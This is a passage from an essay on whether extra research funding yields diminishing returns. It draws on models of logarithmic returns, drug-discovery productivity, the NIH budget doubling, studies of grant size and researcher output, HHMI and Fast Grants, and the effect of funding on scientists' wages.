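- Each problem has a benefit and a difficulty, which is the amount of work needed to solve it.
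- The difficulties spread fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude.
- Harder problems are not systematically more or less valuable than easier ones.
- The benefits are not too heavy-tailed.

Suppose the field has about as many problems that cost $1 million to $10 million to solve as problems that cost $10 million to $100 million. The two groups bring similar benefits, but solving the harder group costs ten times as much. If researchers start with the easiest problems, each tenfold increase in total spending pays for one more group and adds the same benefit as the previous one.

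Cotton-Barratt considers three ways researchers might tackle the problems. If they know everything, they can start with the problems that offer the most benefit per unit of cost. If they know only the difficulties, they can start with the easiest. If they know nothing, they can work on all the problems in parallel with equal resources. He finds roughly logarithmic returns in all three cases over the middle part of a field's life, though working on everything at once distorts the pattern somewhat.

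In his main numerical example, a field has 100 problems with equal benefits. The easiest takes 1 unit of work, and each problem after that takes 5% more work than the one before, so the hardest takes about 125 units.

| Total work done | Problems solved, easiest first | Problems solved, all in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 49 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 58 |
| 2,000 | 94 | 81 |

The pattern resembles that of the 1,000 projects. Researchers who know which problems are easiest solve more of them at every budget, but they gain less from an increase. Going from 1,000 units to 2,000 lets them solve 14 more problems, while researchers who work on everything at once solve 23 more. Cotton-Barratt doubts that the slower decline would appear in most real fields. It occurs in the model because each solved problem leaves more effort for the rest. In real fields, however, the number of open questions usually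 grows as people do more work.

His fourth assumption matters most for the argument against extra money. Cotton-Barratt excludes fields in which one discovery is much larger than the next biggest, because progress there would come in a jump rather than follow a smooth curve. Someone who believes that a few questions account for most of the value in a field therefore cannot use this model to show that the field's returns are logarithmic.

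For fields of that kind, he suggests a model of a single problem of unknown difficulty. A solution might cost anything from $1 million to $1 billion, with each order of magnitude equally likely. Spending $10 million then gives a one in three chance of success, $100 million gives two in three, and $1 billion makes success certain. The expected benefit again rises logarithmically, but the returns diminish because nobody knows how hard the problem is, not because of a heavy tail.

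Logarithmic returns are also a special case of best-first selection. In the 100-problem example, the amount of money a funder can spend at a return better than x is roughly proportional to 1/x, which is a Pareto tail with an α of 1. When α is above 1, each tenfold increase in spending multiplies the total value by a constant, as in the example with an α of 1.5. When α is exactly 1, each tenfold increase only adds a constant amount, so returns fall faster. An α of 1 may describe the difficulty of scientific problems reasonably well. For the projects a funder can choose from, a higher α seems more plausible, because there are always many ways to spend money on slightly useful research.

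### A sudden increase in an old field and a new one

The "total resources" in the logarithmic rule include everything ever spent on the field, which greatly affects what a new donor should expect. If spending grows exponentially, the total doubles at regular intervals, so the rule implies that progress is steady. In 1978, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher had reasoned in reverse. He observed that first-rate discoveries arrived at a steady rate while resources grew exponentially, and inferred that returns must be logarithmic.

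Cotton-Barratt illustrates the rule with medical research. If spending grows by 3% a year and research adds six months of healthy life every decade, each 3% increase in the total adds about 0.6 months. If a donor raises the budget to ten times its usual level for one year, total spending rises by 30% instead of 3%, and the gain is about 5.3 months instead of 0.6, nearly nine times as much. If the donor keeps this up for a decade, the gain is about 30 months instead of six, or five times as much.

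So even with logarithmic returns, a sudden increase in funding can speed up an old field almost in proportion at first, because the new money is small compared with all past spending. The effect is weaker in a young field. If one year's ordinary budget equals half of all past spending, a year at ten times that budget brings only 4.4 times the usual progress. Both calculations assume that the donor can immediately buy ten times as much research of the same quality.

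The rule is least reliable at the beginning and the end of a field. Cotton-Barratt expects returns to be higher than logarithmic early on and lower near the end. He cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who found that the number of first-rate contributors rises with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, and with the square root of that total in new ones. Under the square-root relation, ten times as many contributors would include about 3.2 times as many first-rate ones. Cotton-Barratt is unsure how well the number of first-rate contributors measures progress.

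### When money changes the list of projects

All these models assume a fixed set of problems or projects. But a funder who advertises a large sum may attract proposals that people would not otherwise have written, and many of those may be mediocre.

Whether that does any harm again depends on what the funder knows. Suppose another 1,000 projects, each worth 1, join the original list. An informed funder loses nothing, because the new projects go to the bottom of the ranking. If the funder selects at random, the average value falls from 3 to 2, and a hundred projects have an expected value of 200 instead of 300. Returns can therefore fall even for a funder who can't identify the best projects, but the cause is the added weak proposals, and the same would happen with a thin tail.

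A funder can also test projects before committing much money to them, and a heavy tail helps here. *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018) studied how a company should divide a limited number of users between tests of new ideas. A test with few users is noisy, so it reliably detects only very large effects. If α is below 3, those large effects make up so much of the value that many small tests are better than a few big ones. If α is above 3, a very small test is almost useless, because its result is hardly ever clear enough to change the company's decision.

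By their approximate argument, the value of a small test on n users grows as

n^((α − 1)/2)

With an α of 1.5, running a test on ten times as many users makes it about 1.8 times as valuable. Splitting those users evenly among ten tests of equally promising ideas gives ten times the value of the original test.

Azevedo and colleagues then examined about 1,500 experiments on Microsoft's search engine Bing, where an average test involved about 20 million users. They estimated that the exponent was between 1 and 2 and concluded that the tests were larger than necessary. If Bing tested more ideas with fewer users each, they found, its gains would grow almost in proportion to the number of ideas. Bing could run 20% more experiments just by no longer filtering ideas beforehand. The company's engineers had reason to distrust that filtering, because they had found that they were poor at judging which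 ideas would work.

A research funder could try something similar with small pilot grants, but only where a pilot would reveal a great success early. Bing gets its answer in about a week. Azevedo and colleagues warn against applying their estimates to very different settings, such as programmes against poverty. A funder might also run short of good ideas. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) cautions that the average quality of ideas may fall when a company tests ten times as many. It also mentions a common industry belief that big wins are frequent in products that nobody has yet improved much and rare in those that engineers have already refined.

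## What happened when whole fields got much more money?

On most measures, research spending has grown far faster than progress since the 1930s. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, documented this for the United States economy as a whole and for a range of industries, products and firms. They split growth into two parts:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

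Research productivity is the amount of growth per effective researcher. The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the wage of a highly skilled worker, so a budget increase that only pays for higher salaries doesn't count as more research.

Their best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years. The doubling went on for decades, but achieving it came to take more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In farming, American yields of maize, soybeans, cotton and wheat grew at a fairly steady rate, while research on better maize and soybean seeds grew more than twentyfold by the narrowest measure. Research productivity for the four crops fell by about 5% a year on average.

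In medicine, the number of new drugs per unit of research fell about fivefold between 1970 and 2014, even after a partial recovery from 2007. For cancer, the years of life saved per scientific article fell only slightly, but the years saved per clinical trial fell severalfold. Sobkowicz (2026) notes in *Below the Surface*, a review of the health of science, that research productivity across the whole economy has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, or about 5% a year.

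These figures depend on measuring progress as a percentage. *Should-Read*, a short Equitable Growth comment on the work, questions why steady percentage growth should be the benchmark. After 43 years of doubling every two years, a computer chip holds about three million times as many transistors as at the start. The next doubling therefore adds about three million times as many transistors as the first one did, with 18 times as many researchers. Measured by transistors added, research productivity rose more than 100,000-fold.

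The figures are consistent with the extra researchers having achieved a lot. By the definition above, a workforce the size of the one in the early 1970s would have needed about 36 years to solve the problems of the 2010s and achieve a doubling that took two. The problems had become harder, and the industry kept up its pace by spending more. One likely reason they became harder, which Sobkowicz takes from earlier work, is that each generation of researchers has more to learn before it can contribute anything new.

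### Earlier versions of the claim

Rescher had inferred logarithmic returns from the same kind of pattern in 1978. Cotton-Barratt adds the example of American drug approvals, which came at a roughly steady rate while spending on them grew exponentially.

*Pushing the complexity barrier* (Gros, 2012) estimates how the accuracy of weather forecasts grows with computing power. Computing power doubled every year and a half, while accuracy doubled about every ten years for one-day forecasts and about every forty years for seven-day forecasts. The elasticity of accuracy with respect to computing power is therefore 1.5/10, or 0.15, for one-day forecasts and 1.5/40, or about 0.04, for seven-day forecasts. Ten times the computing power would make a one-day forecast about 1.4 times as accurate and a seven-day forecast about 1.09 times as accurate. Gros sees the same pattern in life expectancy. In the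 country where people live longest, women's life expectancy rose by about 2.4 years per decade for 170 years, while health spending grew exponentially for at least the last fifty of those years.

Neither example is good evidence about the effect of research money. Computing power became far cheaper over the period, so the weather services' budgets grew much less than their computing power. The elasticity with respect to money must therefore be higher than 0.15. Most health spending pays for treating patients rather than for research, and people also live longer because of better food, housing and sanitation.

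### The rising cost of new drugs

Drugs allow a more direct comparison of money and results, because regulators approve a countable number each year. In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, Scannell, Blanckley and colleagues (2012) calculated that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, after inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. At that rate, the research cost of a new drug rises about a hundredfold in sixty years. They called this trend Eroom's law, from "Moore's law" with the name spelled backwards.

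The decline is surprising, because over the same decades chemists learned to make and test far more compounds for the same money. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, offer an explanation. A drug company cannot try every compound on patients, so it chooses among them using laboratory tests and animal experiments. How well it chooses depends on how closely the results correlate with what happens in patients. In their model, raising that correlation by 0.1 can help as much as testing ten or even a hundred times as many compounds.

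A simple version of the calculation shows why. Suppose the true quality of compounds follows a bell curve, and the company develops whichever one scores best on the test. That compound's expected quality is the correlation between test scores and true quality, multiplied by the expected best score, with quality and scores both measured in standard deviations above the average.

| Compounds tested | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.6 |
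|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.62 | 1.94 |
| 10,000 | 1.93 | 2.31 |
| 100,000 | 2.19 | 2.63 |

Using the better test on 1,000 compounds gives about the same result as using the worse one on 10,000. The best score rises very slowly with the number of compounds because a bell curve has a thin tail. Testing more compounds would help more if the tail were heavier.

Scannell and Bosley suspect that the tests have become less accurate on average. A test that predicts well soon leads to good treatments, and companies then lose interest in that disease, which leaves them working on diseases without a good test. This is a hypothesis, and in earlier work Scannell also blamed stricter regulation and the growing stock of cheap older drugs that a new one has to beat. Even so, the model shows that a budget increase spent entirely on testing more compounds may achieve very little, while a much smaller one spent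 on a better test could achieve a lot.

### The doubling of the NIH budget

The changes described so far took place over decades. The best-known sudden increase came when the US Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health, from about $13.6 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003. After that, the budget grew more slowly than the cost of doing research. The agency's statistics, rounded here, show what happened to its main research grants.

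| Year | Applications | New and renewed grants | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 24,000 | 7,500 | 31% |
| 2003 | 35,000 | 10,400 | 30% |
| 2006 | 46,000 | 9,100 | 20% |

While the budget was growing, the number of grants rose by 39%, much less than the budget did, partly because the average grant also became larger. Applications rose even faster than grants, so applicants' chances did not improve. Universities had responded to the new money by building laboratories and hiring scientists, who then needed their own grants. Applications kept rising after the budget stopped growing, and by 2006 only one in five succeeded.

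Part of the drop follows from arithmetic. Suppose every grant runs for four years and a funder's budget grows by 15% a year, about the rate of the doubling. If growth then stops, the only money for new grants comes from those that are ending, which began four years earlier, when the funder made far fewer grants. The number of new grants therefore falls by about a third in one year, even though total spending hasn't fallen. The actual fall was smaller, 12% over three years, partly because the NIH budget still grew a little.

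The fall in success rates came at a bad time for young scientists. Laboratories had used the new money to take on doctoral students and junior researchers, many of whom were now ready to apply for their first grants. In 1980, scientists with a PhD typically won their first major NIH grant in their mid-thirties. By the mid-2000s, the average age was about 42. Most of that rise came before the doubling, but the extra money did not reverse it.

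The episode is a good argument for increasing budgets gradually, or for telling people in advance when the money will end. It is a weaker argument against spending more, since the NIH still made about 1,600 more of these grants in 2006 than in 1998. It is very hard to tell whether medical discoveries came faster as a result, because the money went to nearly every part of biomedicine at once and left no similar field for comparison.

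### What the next dollar earned

To estimate a marginal return, economists need changes in funding that were unrelated to how promising the research was. Otherwise they may credit the money with successes that would have happened anyway.

*Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) studied funding differences that arise from the NIH's rules. The NIH's review committees specialise in areas of science, while the institutes that fund grants mostly specialise in diseases. An institute looks at how an application ranked within its committee, so a good application may miss out because its committee saw many better ones. As a result, some combinations of disease and science receive more money than others with equally good proposals. The researchers found that an extra $10 million led to two to three more patents by drug and biotechnology companies.

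The effect is statistically distinguishable from zero, but its dollar value is much less certain because a few patents are worth a great deal and most are worth little. Extra money for research on one disease was at least as likely to lead to drug patents for other diseases as for that one. An evaluation of cancer research that counted only cancer drugs would therefore miss at least half of the effect.

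Clancy points out in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* that a single programme may not represent public research as a whole. In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) avoid this problem by studying five large US agencies together over more than seventy years. They identified 257 significant changes in the agencies' research budgets and read presidential speeches, committee reports and newspapers to find out why Congress made each one. They discarded 46 that were responses to the state of the economy, such as stimulus packages, and kept those with other motives, such as reaching the moon or fighting cancer.

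*The Returns to Government R&D* follows productivity for 15 years after each budget change, using data and methods revised in December 2025. If a budget increase for civilian research raises the government's total stock of research by 1%, business productivity ends up about 0.2% higher. Part of this gain comes indirectly, through new roads, schools and other public infrastructure. Without that part, the gain is 0.11%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09% to 0.15%. The estimated return is between 140% and 210% a year, depending on the method. An earlier abstract of the paper had put it at 150% to 300%.

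The elasticity estimate is less certain than its narrow confidence interval suggests. Much of the variation in funding comes from NASA's budget, especially during the space race. Without NASA, the estimate is still 0.11, but the interval widens to between 0.08 and 0.20. When the analysis also separates civilian from military research, leaving out NASA widens the interval enough to include zero. Fieldhouse and Mertens could not tell whether military research had a positive or negative effect on productivity. They also warn that returns today may differ from the postwar average.

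Other methods support the same conclusion. Fieldhouse and Mertens cite work by Arnaud Dyèvre, who used data on individual companies and their patents and found that government research benefits other firms two to three times as much as private research does.

The most recent official estimate is lower. In *Estimating the Economic Effects of Federally Funded R&D*, Campbell, Nelson and colleagues (2026) at the Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress on the cost of legislation, considered an extra $30 billion a year for civilian research over ten years, an increase of about a third. They estimated that each federal dollar would add between $3.57 and $3.82 to national income over 30 years, in present value, but only 35 to 48 cents over the first ten.

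Those figures average two different results. A calculation based mainly on Fieldhouse and Mertens gives more than $5 per dollar, while one that counts the additional researchers and their training gives about $2. The second calculation also takes its numbers of researchers from Fieldhouse and Mertens, so if their work is wrong, both estimates would have to change.

If reviewers can rank proposals accurately, returns should fall as budgets grow. Campbell and colleagues also looked for signs of this. They roughly compared the effects of small changes in NIH funding with the estimated effect of a 40% change, and found no strong evidence of a difference. Extra figures from Fieldhouse and Mertens showed none either, though these were imprecise. This is some of the best evidence against the view that additional money mostly buys lesser work, but it applies only to moderate increases. Campbell and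 colleagues say they have no basis for extending their estimates beyond $30 billion a year.

### How productivity can fall while research still pays

Research productivity can fall while marginal returns stay high, because productivity here means percentage growth per researcher, while returns depend on how much that growth is worth. In an invented example, an economy of $4 trillion has 10,000 researchers, whose work raises output by 1% a year. That is $40 billion, or $4 million per researcher. Decades later, the economy has grown to $20 trillion and employs 100,000 researchers, who still raise output by 1% a year. Research productivity, as Bloom and colleagues define it, has fallen by 90%. But 1% of output is now $200 billion, or $2 million per researcher, so the value of each researcher's work has only halved.

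That is still an average, and if the elasticity is 0.2, one more researcher adds a fifth of it, or $400,000. If that person costs $250,000 a year, hiring them is worthwhile even if the gain lasts only one year, and most improvements last longer. The return stays high because a useful idea can improve production throughout a large economy, while the research costs the same however many people use the result.

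The estimates by Fieldhouse and Mertens have the same structure. The government's stock of research is worth only about 6% of national income, so a small percentage gain in productivity is large compared with its cost:

0.11 / 0.06 ≈ 1.8, or a return of about 180% a year

If that elasticity held at any scale, a tenfold increase in the stock would multiply productivity by 10^0.11, or about 1.3. The return on the next dollar would fall from 180% to about 24%. Subtracting the 16% of its value that research is assumed to lose each year would leave about 8%, so the increase would use up almost all of the unusually high return.

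The 0.11 refers to the productivity of all businesses, which also depends on private research, management and much else. Government research could produce ten times as many useful results and still raise total productivity by only a modest percentage. The 0.11 therefore doesn't show that ten times the money buys only 1.3 times the research results.

### How much sooner?

If productivity normally grows by 1% a year, a level 0.2% higher puts the economy about ten weeks ahead of where it would have been. In the calculation that Campbell and colleagues base mainly on Fieldhouse and Mertens, the effect of the extra $30 billion a year would peak in 2047, when productivity would be 0.4% higher and the economy almost five months ahead. In their other calculation, the effect is still growing in 2056.

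A donor cannot use such averages to predict when a particular treatment will arrive. Productivity might rise because researchers finished an important project three years early, or because they completed many small ones that nobody would otherwise have attempted. Bloom and colleagues compare total effort with total growth, which doesn't separate these cases either. National income also largely leaves out some of what donors care about most, such as extra years of life for retired people.

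After an increase in civilian research budgets, Fieldhouse and Mertens find more researchers at work after three to eight years, more valuable patents after seven to thirteen, and clearly higher productivity only after eight to fifteen. Some of this delay comes from outside research. Federal agencies take up to seven years to spend all the money Congress gives them in a single year, and businesses need time to adopt new methods. A private donor who pays quickly for a result that people can use at once might wait much less. But the researchers still have to be found or trained, and in these data the number of new doctorates in science and engineering rose noticeably only seven or eight years after the budget did.

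## What does a larger grant buy?

A standard NIH research grant, worth about $1.7 million, leads to roughly one extra paper by the winning scientist over the next five years. Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity*, estimated this from all applications for such grants between 1980 and 2000. The NIH funds applications roughly in order of their reviewers' scores until the money runs out, so an application just above the cutoff is hardly any better than one just below it. If the scientists just above the cutoff then publish more, the grant is the likely reason. Comparing all winners with all losers would exaggerate the effect, because winners tend to be better scientists.

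One additional paper over five years was an increase of about 7%, so unsuccessful applicants must still have published about 14 papers on average in that time, probably with funding from other sources. Jacob and Lefgren's result fits a competitive market for research funding, in which a scientist who misses one grant finds another.

The estimate therefore measures what winning a particular grant is worth to a scientist, which can be much less than what $1.7 million of research achieves. Suppose the losers replaced 80% of the money. The two groups' budgets would then differ by only $340,000, and the extra paper would have cost a fifth as much as it seems to. A funder that supports a losing applicant also has less for other scientists, so the one who ends up without money may never have applied to the NIH. More money for the whole system could achieve a good deal even if winning a particular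 grant changes little for the applicant. But a donor who picks strong applicants whom others would soon have funded mostly saves those funders money.

American education researchers have published more papers after winning a grant, but those papers have been cited less on average. Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes*, studied 8,715 education grants from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) between 1990 and 2020. They compared researchers who had already received their first grant with researchers who would receive one later, rather than with people who never won one. Researchers published more after the award in all four of the NSF's education divisions, but their papers received 9 to 15 fewer citations on average. The drop in citations was statistically significant in three of the four divisions.

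A grant can add value even if it lowers the average number of citations per paper. If someone has three papers with 30 citations each and adds a fourth with 10, the average falls from 30 to 25 but the total rises from 90 to 100. Gao and colleagues also left out everyone who won two or more NSF grants, who may well be the people whose first grant went best. And a study meant for teachers can be useful even if other academics don't cite it. Still, these results give no sign that the grants made the typical paper better.

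### More money for the same researcher

Most grants go to people who already have some money, so a funder also needs to know how output changes as a researcher's budget grows. Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues (2016), in *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns*, compared grants with publications for 12,720 researchers in Quebec from 1998 to 2012. Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, did the same for 374 scientists funded by Canada's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council. Both papers estimated the elasticity of output with respect to funding. The figures in brackets exclude researchers who had an unusually strong influence on the estimate.

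| Researchers | Papers | Highly cited papers |
|---|---|---|
| Quebec, health | 0.25 (0.40) | 0.24 (0.64) |
| Quebec, natural sciences and engineering | 0.32 (0.92) | 0.24 (1.22) |
| Quebec, social sciences | 0.19 (0.64) | 0.08 (0.38) |
| Canada, animal biology | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Canada, chemistry | 0.84 | 0.22 |
| Canada, ecology and evolution | 0.39 | 0.43 |

Nearly all of these elasticities are below 1, so researchers with more money produce less per dollar. At an elasticity of 0.4, researchers with ten times the money publish about 2.5 times as many papers.

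The exact numbers are less reliable. Removing 60 of the 3,142 natural scientists and engineers in Quebec raised their elasticity for papers from 0.32 to 0.92. This is probably partly because the method uses logarithms. Zero has no logarithm, and about a fifth of the researchers had no grants, so the result depends on the small number substituted for zero. The estimates for highly cited papers have the same problem, since many researchers have none.

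Larger grants look more productive when output is measured in citations rather than papers. Fortin and Currie's elasticities for total citations were 0.76, 1.14 and 0.73, none statistically distinguishable from 1. Mongeon and colleagues report elasticities of 0.2 to 0.3 for citations per paper, which means that better-funded researchers' papers are cited more on average. They interpret these figures as falling returns, but the elasticity would be zero if twice the money bought twice as many equally cited papers.

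In Quebec, researchers' output rose quickly with funding up to about C$50,000 a year and more slowly after that. In the natural sciences and engineering, it began to fall at around C$300,000. The 20 best-funded researchers in each field had between 27 and 40 times as much money as their colleagues. They published about six times as many papers in health, five times as many in the natural sciences and engineering, and 19 times as many in the social sciences.

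Many of these 20 were deans or heads of department, particularly in the natural sciences and engineering. Mongeon and colleagues suggest that such people may lend their name to an application while their co-applicants do the research. Because the study splits each grant equally among the applicants, it would credit the dean with money that somebody else spent, and returns would seem to fall faster than they do. Funders also give larger grants to better scientists, who would have published more anyway, and this biases the results in the other direction.

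Following the same people over time removes some of this bias. Fortin and Currie found that scientists whose funding rose between one four-year period and the next did not, on average, publish more. This is fairly strong but not conclusive evidence against large effects. Scientists often win larger grants after a few unusually good years, and their output then tends to return to normal, which could hide a real benefit of the money.

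Some of a larger grant also goes to university overheads rather than the laboratory. Across 5,143 grants worth $9.85 billion from the NIH's mental health institute, universities charged an average of 48% on top of direct research costs to pay for buildings and administration. According to *Indirect costs and scientific impact at NIMH*, each 10% increase in that rate was associated with only 0.3 more papers per grant. The higher rate may have contributed little to even that increase, because universities that charge more may also have better laboratories.

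### More grants or larger ones

Falling returns for each researcher are an argument for giving smaller grants to more people. Fortin and Currie calculated that a scientist with twice the average grant should have a best paper with 58% more citations than the best paper of a scientist with an average grant. But when they compared that scientist with two others who each had an average grant, the larger grant's best paper had 14% fewer citations, on average, than the best paper from the pair. The two smaller grants also led to 20% more highly cited papers. Funding a second scientist did more than doubling the first one's grant because results varied so much among scientists with equal funding.

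Whether this holds elsewhere depends on how heavy the tail is. If the value of a grant's best result grows as (size of grant)^b, doubling the size of every grant multiplies the best result by 2^b. With a Pareto tail, doubling the number of grants multiplies it by about 2^(1/α). More grants are therefore better than larger ones when

b < 1/α

A heavier tail raises the dividing line, which strengthens the case for backing more people. With an α of 1.5, the line is 0.67. Fortin and Currie's elasticities for a scientist's most-cited paper were 0.57 in animal biology, 0.58 in ecology and evolution, and 0.79 in chemistry, so a funder should make more grants in the first two fields and larger ones in chemistry. With an α of 3, which means a lighter tail, the line is 0.33 and larger grants would be better in all three.

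All of this assumes the funder can find more scientists as good as those it already supports. That was plausible in Canada around 2002, because the research council funded most university scientists and was choosing between people already at work. It is less plausible in a small field, where the next candidate may be a beginner.

Some work, such as building a particle accelerator, can't be divided among small grants, and Fortin and Currie acknowledge the impact of the Human Genome Project. But Sobkowicz mentions an analysis of 65 million papers, patents and software products in which small teams more often took a field in a new direction, while large teams tended to develop existing ideas. If that pattern holds and larger grants fund larger teams, a funder who makes grants bigger may also shift research toward developing existing ideas.

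### Results too rare to count

None of these studies is large enough to show a funder whether larger grants lead to more rare breakthroughs. Suppose one grant in 200 leads to a major discovery, and larger grants raise the chance to one in 100. If half of Fortin and Currie's 374 scientists had the larger grants, that half would make about two major discoveries and the other half about one. Researchers couldn't distinguish that difference from luck, and would need roughly 4,700 grants of each size to detect it reliably.

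Highly cited papers are a partial substitute for major discoveries, because there are enough of them to count. But the Canadian studies define them as roughly the top 5% or 10% of papers in a field, and most of those are far from major discoveries. A result that saves lives may also appear in a paper that few scientists cite.

Counting papers can also make research look more productive than it is. Careers depend on the count, so researchers have a reason to split one result into several papers and to avoid risky projects. Sobkowicz adds that funders' own reports are no better as evidence. When he asked funding agencies how many of their projects had failed to deliver the promised breakthrough, they said either that none had or that they did not provide such information. Nearly every final report describes the project as a success because the scientist, the university and the agency all benefit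 from that description.

### The same money for different people

*Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (Bertolotti, Myers and Tham, 2025) used a survey of 4,003 professors at about 150 American universities and research institutions instead of counting results. Professors said, for example, how much salary they would give up for another $250,000 or $1 million of guaranteed research money over five years. Someone who would give up a lot presumably expects to do a lot with the money. The median professor would give up 10 cents of salary for each dollar of research money.

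From the answers, Bertolotti and colleagues estimated a production function for each professor:

output = productivity × budget^γ × research time^(1 − γ)

The model assumes that the exponents add up to 1, so twice the money and twice the time produce twice the output. The survey helps to estimate γ, the elasticity for money alone. It was between 0.2 and 0.6 for about four-fifths of the professors, so ten times the budget with the same working hours would give between 1.6 and 4 times the output. These elasticities are close to most of the Canadian ones for papers, even though the method is completely different. Money mattered most in chemistry and engineering and least in social sciences such as economics. The result for economics is compatible with *Science under Threat?* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026), which reports that after the US government began cancelling research grants in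 2025, economists at universities that depend heavily on federal money did not reduce their output more than other American economists.

In this model, returns fall because a professor's time is limited. The average professor spends 18.5 hours a week on research and another 4.5 trying to raise money. With a γ of 0.4, a professor who spent those 4.5 hours on research instead would produce about 14% more on the same budget. Guaranteeing a grant for longer might therefore raise output as much as making the grant considerably larger.

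After adjusting for field and other characteristics, a professor at the 90th percentile of self-assessed productivity expected to get about 30 times as much out of the same money and time as one at the 10th. Bertolotti and colleagues calculated that if a planner who knew all these numbers redistributed research money and administrative duties within each of five broad fields, total output would rise by about 160% without any extra money. Nearly all of the gain would come from moving money. The planner would mostly change who had the large budgets, and budgets would become slightly less unequal.

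Bertolotti and colleagues estimate that reaching the same output under the present allocation would take about 41% more research money, or $14 billion a year. That is hard to reconcile with a 160% rise in output, which would take about eleven times the money for a professor with a γ of 0.4 and fixed working hours. The researchers attribute part of the gap to professors spending less time on fundraising once they have more guaranteed money. The rest comes from where the extra money would go, since raising everyone's guaranteed funds by the same percentage does most for those who already have a lot of them. The $14 billion estimate depends heavily on both effects.

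Bertolotti and colleagues regard the gains they estimate as upper bounds, with good reason. The survey measures beliefs, so an overconfident professor looks productive. The questions were hypothetical, and only about 3% of the professors who received the survey completed it. Real funders also lack the planner's knowledge, and rank, tenure, age, gender and type of research explained little about who had too much or too little money. Women's budgets were about $10,000 a year below the model's ideal, but the average gap between a professor's actual and ideal budget, in either direction, was $70,000.

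A funder who captured a tenth of the gain from better selection would get 16% more output. With a γ of 0.4 and fixed hours, getting the same increase through larger grants would take about 45% more money. Better selection could therefore be worth as much as a large budget increase, but nobody knows how to do it.

### Longer, more tolerant grants

Money also comes with conditions. An ordinary NIH grant has a short review cycle and deliverables fixed in advance, and a scientist whose project fails will struggle to renew the grant. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American charity that funds biomedical scientists, tolerates early failure, judges scientists on long-term success and lets them change direction.

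A grant's terms affect which projects scientists choose. Suppose a safe project is certain to produce a result worth 1, while a risky one has a 10% chance of producing a result worth 30. The risky project has an expected value of 3, so the funder should prefer it. But if a scientist needs a success to renew her grant, the risky project gives her a 90% chance of losing her laboratory, so she will sensibly choose the safe one. The funder then gets a third of the expected value for the same money.

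Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, tested whether HHMI's terms make a difference. Their sample included 73 life scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995, and the researchers followed them until 2006, according to a blog post on the research, Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *make better science less limits longer time* (2009). They compared changes in these scientists' work over time with changes in the work of NIH-funded scientists with similar achievements, giving more weight to those who most resembled the HHMI group. The HHMI scientists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate and moved into new lines of research more often.

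The study is good evidence that the whole HHMI package works, but it can't isolate the effect of the longer, more tolerant terms. HHMI also provides generous budgets and considerable prestige, and its selectors may have noticed promise that publication records don't show. With only 73 people, a few exceptional careers could also account for much of the difference. A funder could find out more by giving equally large grants to similar scientists and choosing at random who gets the HHMI-style terms.

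### Faster grants

A funder can also get results sooner by deciding on grants faster. Review of federal science grants in the United States typically takes 9 to 12 months, according to the Institute for Progress' *How the NSF moved faster than the NIH*. Two NSF programmes for urgent and exploratory work, which can skip outside peer review, usually deliver the money in less than a month.

The economist Tyler Cowen, the Stripe co-founder Patrick Collison and the bioengineer Patrick Hsu started Fast Grants in April 2020 to fund research on COVID-19. The application form took less than 30 minutes, and the founders aimed to decide within 48 hours and pay within a week. They received 4,000 applications in the first week and decided on the first batch over the Easter weekend (Research Money, *A philanthropy-backed experiment in fast, flexible funding for COVID-19 delivered results*).

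The founders later surveyed the recipients, and Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021) gives the results. Of the recipients who responded, 32% said the grant had sped up their work by a few months, and 64% said the work would not have happened without it. One of the projects was SalivaDirect, Yale University's spit test for the virus, which Yale's School of Public Health had not funded in time.

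The 64% figure seems to conflict with Jacob and Lefgren's study, in which unsuccessful applicants apparently found other money. Both may be right, because a scientist can apply elsewhere and wait in an ordinary year, but in the spring of 2020 a grant that arrived nine months later was a poor substitute. The recipients also had a reason to overstate how much the grant mattered, and nobody asked the rejected applicants whether they had done the work anyway. Comparing applicants just above and just below the funding cutoff, as in the NIH study, would give a more reliable answer.

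A faster funding decision can save as much time as a much larger grant. If a scientist waits nine months for a decision and then works for two years, the result arrives after 33 months. A funder who decides within days cuts that to about 24 months. To finish in 24 months despite the nine-month wait, the scientist would have to do two years of work in 15 months, which means working 1.6 times as fast. If the pace of work has an elasticity of 0.4 with respect to money, that would take more than three times the budget. A faster decision saves much less time if the scientist can start on existing funds while she waits.

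## Can money buy the right people?

Most research money pays salaries, so when able researchers are scarce, part of a bigger budget can go to higher pay for people who would have done the work anyway. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) used survey data on American wages and found that government research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, especially in fields close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering.

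### Higher pay or more research

Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, calculates the amount of research by dividing spending by wages, as Bloom and colleagues do. If a budget that pays only salaries rises by 10% and wages rise by 3%, the amount of research rises by about 7% (1.10/1.03 ≈ 1.07). Using the budget to measure effort would overestimate this increase by nearly half. Goolsbee concludes that the usual estimates of what research policy achieves may be 30 to 50% too high, which corresponds to wages rising by 2 to 3% for every 10% added to the budget.

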